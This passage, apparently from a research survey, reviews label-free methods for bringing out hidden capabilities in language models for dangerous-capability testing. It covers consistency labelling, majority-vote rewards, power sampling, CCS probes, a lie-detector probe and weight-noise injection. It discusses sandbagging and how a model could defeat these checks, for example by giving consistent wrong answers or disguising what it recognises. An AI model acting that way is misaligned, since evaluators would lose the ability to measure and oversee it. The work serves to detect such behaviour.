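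| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | With the reference labels | With labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

Without any examples, the base models scored about 48 per cent on GSM8K verification, 50 per cent on Alpaca and 60 per cent on TruthfulQA. ICM's labels contained errors, but they worked better than labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

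Of the four tasks, identifying a blogger's gender is the closest to an ability that people can't demonstrate. Five human annotators got only about 60 per cent right, and prompting the model with human labels didn't bring out its full ability. ICM reached about 80 per cent, matching the result with correct labels. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with the usual idea of a good poem. The method finds a concept that is salient to the model and fits the question, which may not be the concept the evaluator has in mind. If the evaluator asks whether a plan would work, ICM could label plans by whether they sound convincing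 instead of whether they would succeed, since both concepts could fit the question.

### How much simpler techniques achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. Their simplest baseline prompted the model with a few randomly labelled examples, half true and half false. This closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of correct labels. A random label contains no information about the answer, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the kind of question to expect and the form of the answer.

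Two additions recovered most of the rest. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt. The researchers also made the predictions logically consistent between rounds. With prompting alone, the two additions together closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels, the figure was 91 to 99 per cent. Neither addition optimises mutual predictability directly, though bootstrapping may raise it indirectly.

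The same study gives reasons to discount some of ICM's results. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues had used the correct answers to define consistency. If the dataset marked four answers to a question as false, the rule required the same label for all four, so recognising one obvious falsehood was enough to label the other three. The prompts also ended in a stray space, which probably made the untrained models look worse than they were. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a score of about 75 per cent without any examples, compared with about 65 per cent in the original work, so there was much less hidden ability to bring out than the original score suggested.

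They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 per cent, then collapsed to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled 256 examples. An evaluator without correct answers couldn't have known to stop at the peak. The search is also slow because it checks each new label against all the others. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

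All the methods were tested under easy conditions. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had an objective answer, and no misleading feature was more salient than the truth. The same researchers report much worse performance in more realistic tests. When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose by about 10 points with correct labels, but label-free training mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50 and 55 per cent. They suggest that the larger sets of correct labels taught the models something new. If so, label-free training fell behind because it taught the models less, and an evaluator measuring existing ability doesn't want to teach the model anything new.

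### From judging to doing

ICM teaches a model to judge claims, but most dangerous capabilities involve carrying out tasks. Researchers can use the ICM labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores the first model's attempts at a task, and then train the first model on those scores with reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues tried this with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, programming and instruction-following. They trained a second assistant in the same way using high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

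A reward model built on Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so they measure what that model rates highly. In a direct test of the two Sonnet reward models, the one trained on ICM's labels did worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, especially on two hard sets of questions. The ICM-trained model did better than a reward model trained on only 512 human labels. Label-free training might therefore be the better choice for an evaluator who can collect a few hundred expert judgements but not thousands, although the comparison involved ordinary chatbot tasks.

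Small errors by a reward model matter more when success is rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the reward model approves 90 per cent of good attempts and 1 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it approves 90 good ones and 999 bad ones, so about 92 per cent of the attempts that training reinforces are failures. The same reward model would work well if half the attempts succeeded. High accuracy on a balanced set of labelled pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can guide training well on a task where the model being trained seldom succeeds.

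The Claude experiment scored individual replies to prompts, so it did not show that the method works for long, multi-step jobs such as exploring an unfamiliar computer network. Yang and colleagues point out that later results in such work depend on earlier decisions, often made with incomplete information, so it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of an earlier version of ICM, reported that the method didn't work with long inputs because all the labelled examples had to fit in one prompt. The Claude experiment avoided this limit by fine-tuning copies of the model on most of the examples and having each copy relabel the ones it hadn't seen, but that doesn't make a long job easier to judge.

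### Rewards from a majority vote

A model can also generate rewards without a separate judge. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the same question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model on the test questions without showing it the correct answers, as an evaluator might.

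On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 4.6 to 10 per cent, and a Mistral model fell from 0.8 to zero. On graduate-level science questions, the changes across six Qwen and Llama models were small, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. The science results may be a better guide for tests of chemical or biological knowledge than the larger gains in mathematics.

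Zuo and colleagues found that early in training on AIME, the label, which is the majority answer, was correct for only 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. If the right answer is 12 and ten attempts give 7, 7, 7, 3, 4, 5, 9, 15, 20 and 12, the label is 7. The six other wrong answers rightly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct although the label is wrong. But training reinforces only 7, and the one correct attempt earns nothing. The high proportion of correct rewards therefore overstates how much the vote helps the model solve that problem.

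The method also worked less well on harder questions. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model separately on five levels of difficulty, the gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest to 17 on the hardest. They attribute this to the model's lack of relevant prior knowledge. They left tasks that require a series of actions for later work. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, and two sound plans for a long project will rarely match closely enough to count as the same vote.

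### How sharpening helps and harms

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what such rewards do to a model. They call the effect sharpening, meaning that training makes the answers a model already prefers still more likely. If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, a full update raises it to

p′ = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training follows the reward. With k = 2, a share of 40 per cent rises to 57, then to 73, 84 and 91 per cent. Actual updates are smaller but go in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, and the formula is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

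Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers can make sandbagging harder to detect. If the model deliberately gives the same wrong answer in most of its attempts, it will be rewarded for the deception. This training can strengthen an ability that already shows in the most common answers, but on any one question it works against an ability that appears only in a minority of them.

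He and colleagues observed sharpening directly by training a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it had initially preferred. But training on one problem could also help with others. In one experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and its scores on two competition tests still improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, so the training must have strengthened something useful that it already had.

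A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. On AIME 2024, the majority vote of 1,024 attempts by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on about 51 per cent of problems. After training, single attempts averaged 68 per cent. Improvement on some problems evidently spread to others, and the votes could then improve too. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points.

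The gains don't last when the training set is large. On about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched training with correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to make its answers agree with each other. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same early success and later decline. Of the many settings that He and colleagues tried, even the most stable collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer instead produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers the probability, while rewarding certainty at each word led to repetition.

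Training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but not on 512 or more. A dangerous-capability test often has only a few hundred questions, so training on one could be stable or unstable. Without correct answers, the evaluator also can't tell whether accuracy is falling. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how large the majority is and how often the winning answer changes, neither of which requires correct answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from another version of the question or from a separate model, so that the model in training can't as easily earn reward by agreeing with itself.

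The danger of collapse also varies between models. He et al. found that a Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model with extra training in reasoning remained stable. Within a model family, larger models tended to collapse sooner. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Measuring that time requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse by how often the model's rewards match the true ones.

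### When random rewards work too

An improvement after training doesn't always mean the reward was informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. If the limit is a fifth, a word at 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent never meets the limit, because a fifth more would exceed 100 per cent. Even meaningless rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. This helps only if the model has a useful habit to amplify, which some models lacked. Qwen had a useful habit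 of writing out its reasoning as computer code without running it, and random rewards increased the share of answers that did so from 65 to over 90 per cent.

Other researchers suspect that the Qwen models had memorised some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the surprising gains to test material in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the models' internals for the shortcuts that recall those answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead studies how the safeguard affects the variety of a model's answers, using training problems believed to be absent from Qwen's training data. Each explanation may account for part of the gain. Whichever applies, a higher score can come from habits or memories specific to one family of models.

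Zuo and colleagues found that majority voting improved both Llama and Qwen models, so the effect isn't specific to one family, though the average gain on Llama was much smaller than on most of the Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using random rewards as a control. If random rewards work as well as the model's own votes, an evaluator can't conclude that the votes brought out the ability, but the higher score is still evidence that the model can do the task.

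### Sharpening without training

If self-made rewards mainly sharpen what a model already prefers, the training may be unnecessary. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability a base model gives the whole answer. With their setting of α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The model writes a draft, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The method keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that favours the more probable one, and repeats the rewriting and selection many times.

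Sampling at low temperature, the usual way to sharpen a model's answers, favours likely words one at a time. Power sampling favours likely whole answers by raising the probability of each to a power, such as 4. For example, one opening might lead to a single answer with a probability of 40 per cent, and another to two answers with a probability of 30 per cent each. Low temperature makes the second opening more likely, because its answers add up to 60 per cent. Power sampling makes the first more likely, because 0.4⁴ is greater than twice 0.3⁴.

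| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training data or reward, though low temperature accounts for much of them. Power sampling produced nearly nine times as much text as ordinary sampling, which is still practical for a test of a few hundred questions. An evaluator who estimates a model's ability from ordinary samples alone could easily understate it by half.

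Power sampling did much less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a Qwen base model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning using correct answers. On 120 AIME problems, training raised accuracy from 10 to 19.3 per cent, but power sampling did not consistently improve it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the p^α distribution more closely than sampling does. The gains were erratic, which suggests that the benefit comes simply from finding answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

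Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write its own answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely next word wherever it differed from the base model's. They did this at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet it recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. The base model evidently needed steering at only a few points to achieve most of the gain. But the word choices at those points came from a model trained on correct answers, and the fixed rules they tried, such as inserting "Wait", did not replace them.

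### Problems that a model sets itself

Some systems also let a model invent the questions. In designs that He and colleagues describe, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, attempts them. In a system called R-Zero, the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50 per cent confident, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. The solver still learns from majority votes, so training can reinforce wrong answers that most attempts share here too. Yang and colleagues add that invented tasks help only if they remain varied, solvable and relevant.

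Outside checks are more dependable when they exist. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they count towards the vote, so that a wrong answer doesn't win just because it is common. Absolute Zero, another system that He and colleagues describe, has a model write programming problems and runs the code to see whether a solution works. He and colleagues also trained models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. The model's verdicts became less accurate at first as it learned to exploit the check, but they then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one that reaches the target, whereas there is no comparably easy way to check a ten-year political plan.

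Self-play is little help to an evaluator who isn't allowed to write questions on a subject, because the problems and solutions the model writes could be just as restricted or hazardous.

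## Reading answers from a model's activations without labels

Majority votes and mutually predictable labels come from a model's outputs, which may repeat people's mistakes or conceal what the model could do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct, because a model that answers as its evaluators would can do just as well in training. Researchers have therefore also looked for answers in the model's activations, using probes that need no labels, unlike the deception probes in the auditing game.

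### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the best-known label-free probe, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). If a statement is true, its negation is false, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and they record its activations at the last token of each. The activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers normalise the activations by subtracting the average activation across all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and doing the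 same for the "No" texts.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is true. Training chooses the weights that minimise the loss

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²,

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without it, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything.

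Suppose the probe gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.1. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the confidence loss is 0.1² = 0.01. CCS then averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.9, so the answer is "yes".

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
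| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts. CCS can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but it doesn't show which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "yes" group in principle, because a true statement joined to a false one is false. In their tests, they chose whichever assignment of "yes" and "no" gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers.

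"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. Across the five models that had not trained on most of these datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the trained probe.

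One experiment bears more directly on hidden abilities. The researchers put a list of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to induce the models to continue the pattern. One model, UnifiedQA, did so, and its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The list had little effect on most of the other models, so the result depends largely on one model that was copying errors. Correct answers may be easier to recover from such a model than from one that is deliberately sandbagging.

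Wen and colleagues later found that CCS was 10 percentage points less accurate than Internal Coherence Maximization at checking school arithmetic and 15 points less accurate at choosing the better chatbot reply. Its accuracy also depended heavily on which layer of the network the activations came from. The researchers reported results from the best layer, which an evaluator couldn't have identified without correct answers.

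### Other features that fit the same loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question with an even number of words, and the reverse to the others. Both terms of the loss would be zero, although the probe's output would depend only on whether the word count was even.

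They also prove that, for any probe and any other set of verdicts, there is a probe that gives those verdicts with the same loss. The first two rows of the table show why. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 reverses the verdict on a question without changing the loss, and this can be done for each question separately. With twenty questions, 2²⁰ sets of verdicts, over a million, therefore have the same loss.

The proofs don't establish that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts in experiments that mostly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. From many random starting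 points, it instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

The probe must have used a feature that combines the added word with the answer, such as "Banana" together with "positive" or "Shed" together with "negative". A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability and do badly on consistency. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative", but not these combinations.

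In the second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice.

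A third experiment avoids that difficulty because the prompts never stated Alice's view of the text in question. They only showed her giving wrong answers about companies out of dislike for capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes answered questions about companies as Alice would have, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answers, but another feature was more prominent.

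Even without planted distractions, the label-free methods were more accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. An evaluator without correct answers would have no principled way to decide whether to include that instruction.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss Burns's 2022 reply that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then pick out the one that represents what the model knows. They doubt there would be so few, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to keep track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be as consistent as the truth. Researchers could choose between candidates by asking questions that no human can answer, where a feature for human opinion should stay near 50 per cent.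 But this wouldn't help where people are confident and wrong.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS with each term of the loss removed in turn. On one set of film reviews, the full method was right 87 per cent of the time, the confidence term alone 81 per cent, and the consistency term alone 60 per cent. The consistency term, which was supposed to identify truth, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which was added to prevent evasive answers. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. CCS works when the pairs are constructed so that truth is the most prominent difference between them.

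They also replaced the training with an equation that has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Accuracy stayed about the same. An evaluator can also use the solution to check, without labels, whether the pairs isolate a single feature. The pairs did not do so on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Even when they do, the feature might be something other than truth.

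### Stress tests under less favourable conditions

Farquhar and colleagues tested only methods that read activations, and some of the distractions they used were artificial. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They assumed that an evaluator has unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a base model. Every method had to judge whether a claim was true.

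| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Correct answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Asks the model directly | None |
| Randomly labelled examples | Adds examples with random labels to the prompt | None |
| Bootstrapping | Adds examples with the model's own labels from the previous round | None |
| Random probe | Uses a direction chosen at random | None |
| CCS | Finds consistent and confident verdicts on pairs | None |
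| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uses the direction along which the pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from simple statements about which number is larger | For the easy statements |
| Mixed probe | Minimises the CCS loss on hard examples and errors on easy ones | For the easy statements |
| Ensembles | Combine up to 256 probes, weighted by agreement or by accuracy on easy statements | None, or for the easy statements |

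The researchers also trained probes and wrote prompts with correct labels for the hard task, to estimate the best possible result. The tests were generous in some ways. The researchers picked the layer on which CCS did best on unmodified problems, and they used correct answers to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true". But the models were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

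### When another feature is more salient than truth

In the first test, the model read two solutions to a school arithmetic problem and judged which was correct. The researchers then made one of the two, chosen at random, stand out. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the chosen solution instead had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, and within 2 points when it was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the model represents a professor's agreement much more prominently than punctuation or tense. They also tried normalising the activations differently to reduce such distractions, but this made no appreciable difference in the sycophancy version.

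The second test used political statements from a fact-checking website, and a statement's accuracy was unrelated to whether it was left-wing or right-wing. Every method's answers matched political leaning best when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked about accuracy. Similarly, on online comments, most methods detected general toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The easy-to-hard probe made the same mistakes, so labels on easy data didn't solve the problem.

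In a dangerous-capability test, the feature that stands out might be what experts believe. Suppose security specialists agree that a certain type of system can't be broken into, and a model has found a way to do it. Their opinion appears throughout the model's training text, so a probe could well return that opinion, "impossible". The evaluator would then take the answer as confirmation that the specialists were right. A probe could also err the other way and label a useless plan "dangerous" because its subject has an alarming reputation.

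### When there are few or no positive examples

CCS assumes that the answers are roughly balanced. If half the claims are true, then half the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting the average "Yes" text preserves the difference between truth and falsehood. If all the claims are true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the two averages removes the information about truth along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".

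Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in an arithmetic training set from zero to 100 per cent. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution was correct. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. The argument about averages implies that both cases should be equally bad, so the theory doesn't reliably predict which unbalanced sets will cause trouble.

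They then used computer commands, where real examples of wrongdoing are likely to be rare. Each example was a sequence of ten commands that carried out an ordinary task. The malicious sequences also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. In the training sets, 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

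When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.75 means that a method ranks a safe sequence as more suspicious than a malicious one in a quarter of comparisons. The easy-to-hard probe learned only from statements about numbers, so the lack of malicious examples didn't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75. Two models are too few to establish that easy-to-hard probes improve with model size.

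The results may also reflect peculiarities of the data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter version of the work for Anthropic's blog, reports that features such as answer length interfered with the methods even when the training set was balanced. Some methods could also have picked up on an unintended difference between the safe and malicious examples. At least one command came from a weaker model in 58 per cent of the safe sequences, but in none of the malicious ones.

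An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may have no positive examples at all. If a model proposes 200 designs for a device that nobody has ever built, perhaps three would work, or none. A method designed for two groups of similar size may then split the designs by some other property, such as how detailed they are. The evaluator can't balance the set without knowing which designs work, which is what the probe is meant to determine. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a rough classifier and then rebalancing the data, but point out that salient features could skew this classifier too.

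### When the model does not know

For questions a model can't answer, a good method should give a score in the middle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured relative confidence as

½Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on arithmetic and Var(X) is the variance of all the scores in an equal mixture of the two kinds of claim. If a method is as confident about politics as about arithmetic and the average scores are equal, the result is 50 per cent. If the variance on politics is a tenth of the variance on arithmetic, it is about 91 per cent.

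No method that lacked labels for the hard task reached 60 per cent, although several did well on arithmetic, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS partly learned to tell arithmetic from politics, a salient difference but not the one the researchers wanted. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that mixing two such different kinds of question is unrealistic and made errors like that of CCS more likely.

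A model may lack the information to answer many questions about dangerous capabilities, such as whether an untested procedure would work. A probe still produces a score for any text it receives, so if the method is overconfident, the evaluator can't tell whether a "no" is based on knowledge.

A separate probe could be used to check whether the model knows the answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested probes of this kind, which predict a model's failures from its activations. They scored between 0.58 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, but averaging how often five other models failed on the same question scored 0.86 to 0.93. The probes had mostly detected which questions are hard for every model. They could still be useful as a warning, but they are poor evidence of what one particular model knows.

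### How far ensembles and mixed methods helped

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improvement. If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, a combination of many probes might still include the right feature. If label-free training finds several candidate features, easy labelled examples might help to choose between them.

Both ideas helped in some cases. On the political statements, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose predictions tracked the statements' accuracy more closely than their political leaning, but they still made the equivalent mistake on online comments. On the computer commands with 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, neither the ensembles nor the mixed probe exceeded 0.75, so adding the CCS loss to easy labelled data gave a worse result on the larger model than using the easy data alone. In the mixture of arithmetic and politics, one ensemble weighted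 by accuracy on easy statements lost accuracy on the arithmetic.

The study didn't include fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods, and it used bootstrapping in place of Internal Coherence Maximization, so it doesn't show whether the omitted methods would do better. But the failures affected both prompting and probing, so reading activations is not their only cause.

### Why these failures stay silent

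When a method uses labels, an evaluator can hold some back and measure how often its answers are right. A label-free method is most useful where there are no labels to check it against. Low loss and high confidence don't replace that check, because a probe that tracks the professor's opinion can do as well on both as one that tracks the truth. Testing on easier questions doesn't distinguish the two probes if the professor is right about all of those questions.

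Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would, because both tend to find the most prominent feature. Training the same probe several times from different random starts can expose some failures. The resulting probes disagreed in the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", which would have alerted an evaluator, but they mostly agreed on the wrong feature in the one with Alice's stated opinion.

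An evaluator can test a method without knowing the correct answers by adding a distraction at random, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and seeing whether the method's verdicts follow it. If they do, the method is unreliable on that material. If they don't, the evaluator has ruled out only that distraction, and the data may still contain others that nobody has noticed.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of a label-free method that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method's weakness might not become apparent until it missed something catastrophic. A false "no" in a dangerous-capability test would be similar, because it looks the same as the result for a safe model and gives nobody a reason to investigate. Canavan and colleagues recommend that researchers develop label-free methods on data with known answers that also contains misleading features,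 unbalanced labels and unanswerable questions. This can expose a bad method before it is used, though the real task may have problems that the test data lacks.

### Verdicts instead of performance

Even a correct verdict from a probe doesn't show that the model would perform the task. A model that recognises a working program, for example, might not write one. Evaluators could use the probe's verdicts to score the model's attempts in training, but false approvals would cause the same problems as a reward model's errors when successes are rare.

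Verdicts are more useful for finding out whether a model is hiding knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a technique from criminal investigation, in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and a probe picks the option the model appears to recognise as correct. When Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly, the probe still found the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, the figure was 28 to 40 per cent, nearer to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

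Dingeto also tested a password-locked model that other researchers had built. A detector based on the probe distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89. A detector based on clues from the model's outputs scored 0.85, and combining the two scored 0.93. When developers had used further training to remove knowledge from a model, recognition fell to about the level seen on questions whose answers it had never known. That doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a little fine-tuning can restore some of it. A model trained to disguise what it recognises can also defeat the probe.

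The main version needs labels, since the probe learns its direction from questions the model is known to answer correctly. Dingeto reports that a version without labels finds a similar direction. The detector also requires a copy of the model from before it learned to hide anything, which a developer may have but an outside evaluator usually won't.

Someone has to write the correct option for a multiple-choice question, which is impossible if the answer is unknown and may be illegal or hazardous if it is known. For open questions, Dingeto takes the options from the model's own answers, including answers to prompts that encourage it to do its best. If no known prompt gets the model to produce the right answer, the probe can't select that answer because it won't be among the options.

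## Altering or searching a model's internals to bring out an ability

If no known prompt gets a model to give the right answer, an evaluator who has its weights can alter the model and see whether the answer appears. The evaluator can make random changes, derive changes from a comparison with a better-trained model, or search for the changes that most affect the model's behaviour. Most of these methods need no demonstrations of the task, but nearly all need some way to recognise a good answer.

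### Random noise in the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest alteration, adding a small random number to each weight. This normally lowers a model's score, but a model that is holding back also contains some mechanism that turns good answers into bad ones. If the noise breaks that mechanism before it does much damage to the skill, the score rises.

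The researchers drew the random numbers from a normal distribution and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps. They repeated this five times, producing 500 noisy copies of a model. They then calculated the improvement ratio, which is the best copy's score divided by the original model's score.

| Model | Why it underperformed | Test | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
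|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Instruction in the prompt | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Instruction in the prompt | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 2.48 | 1.05 |
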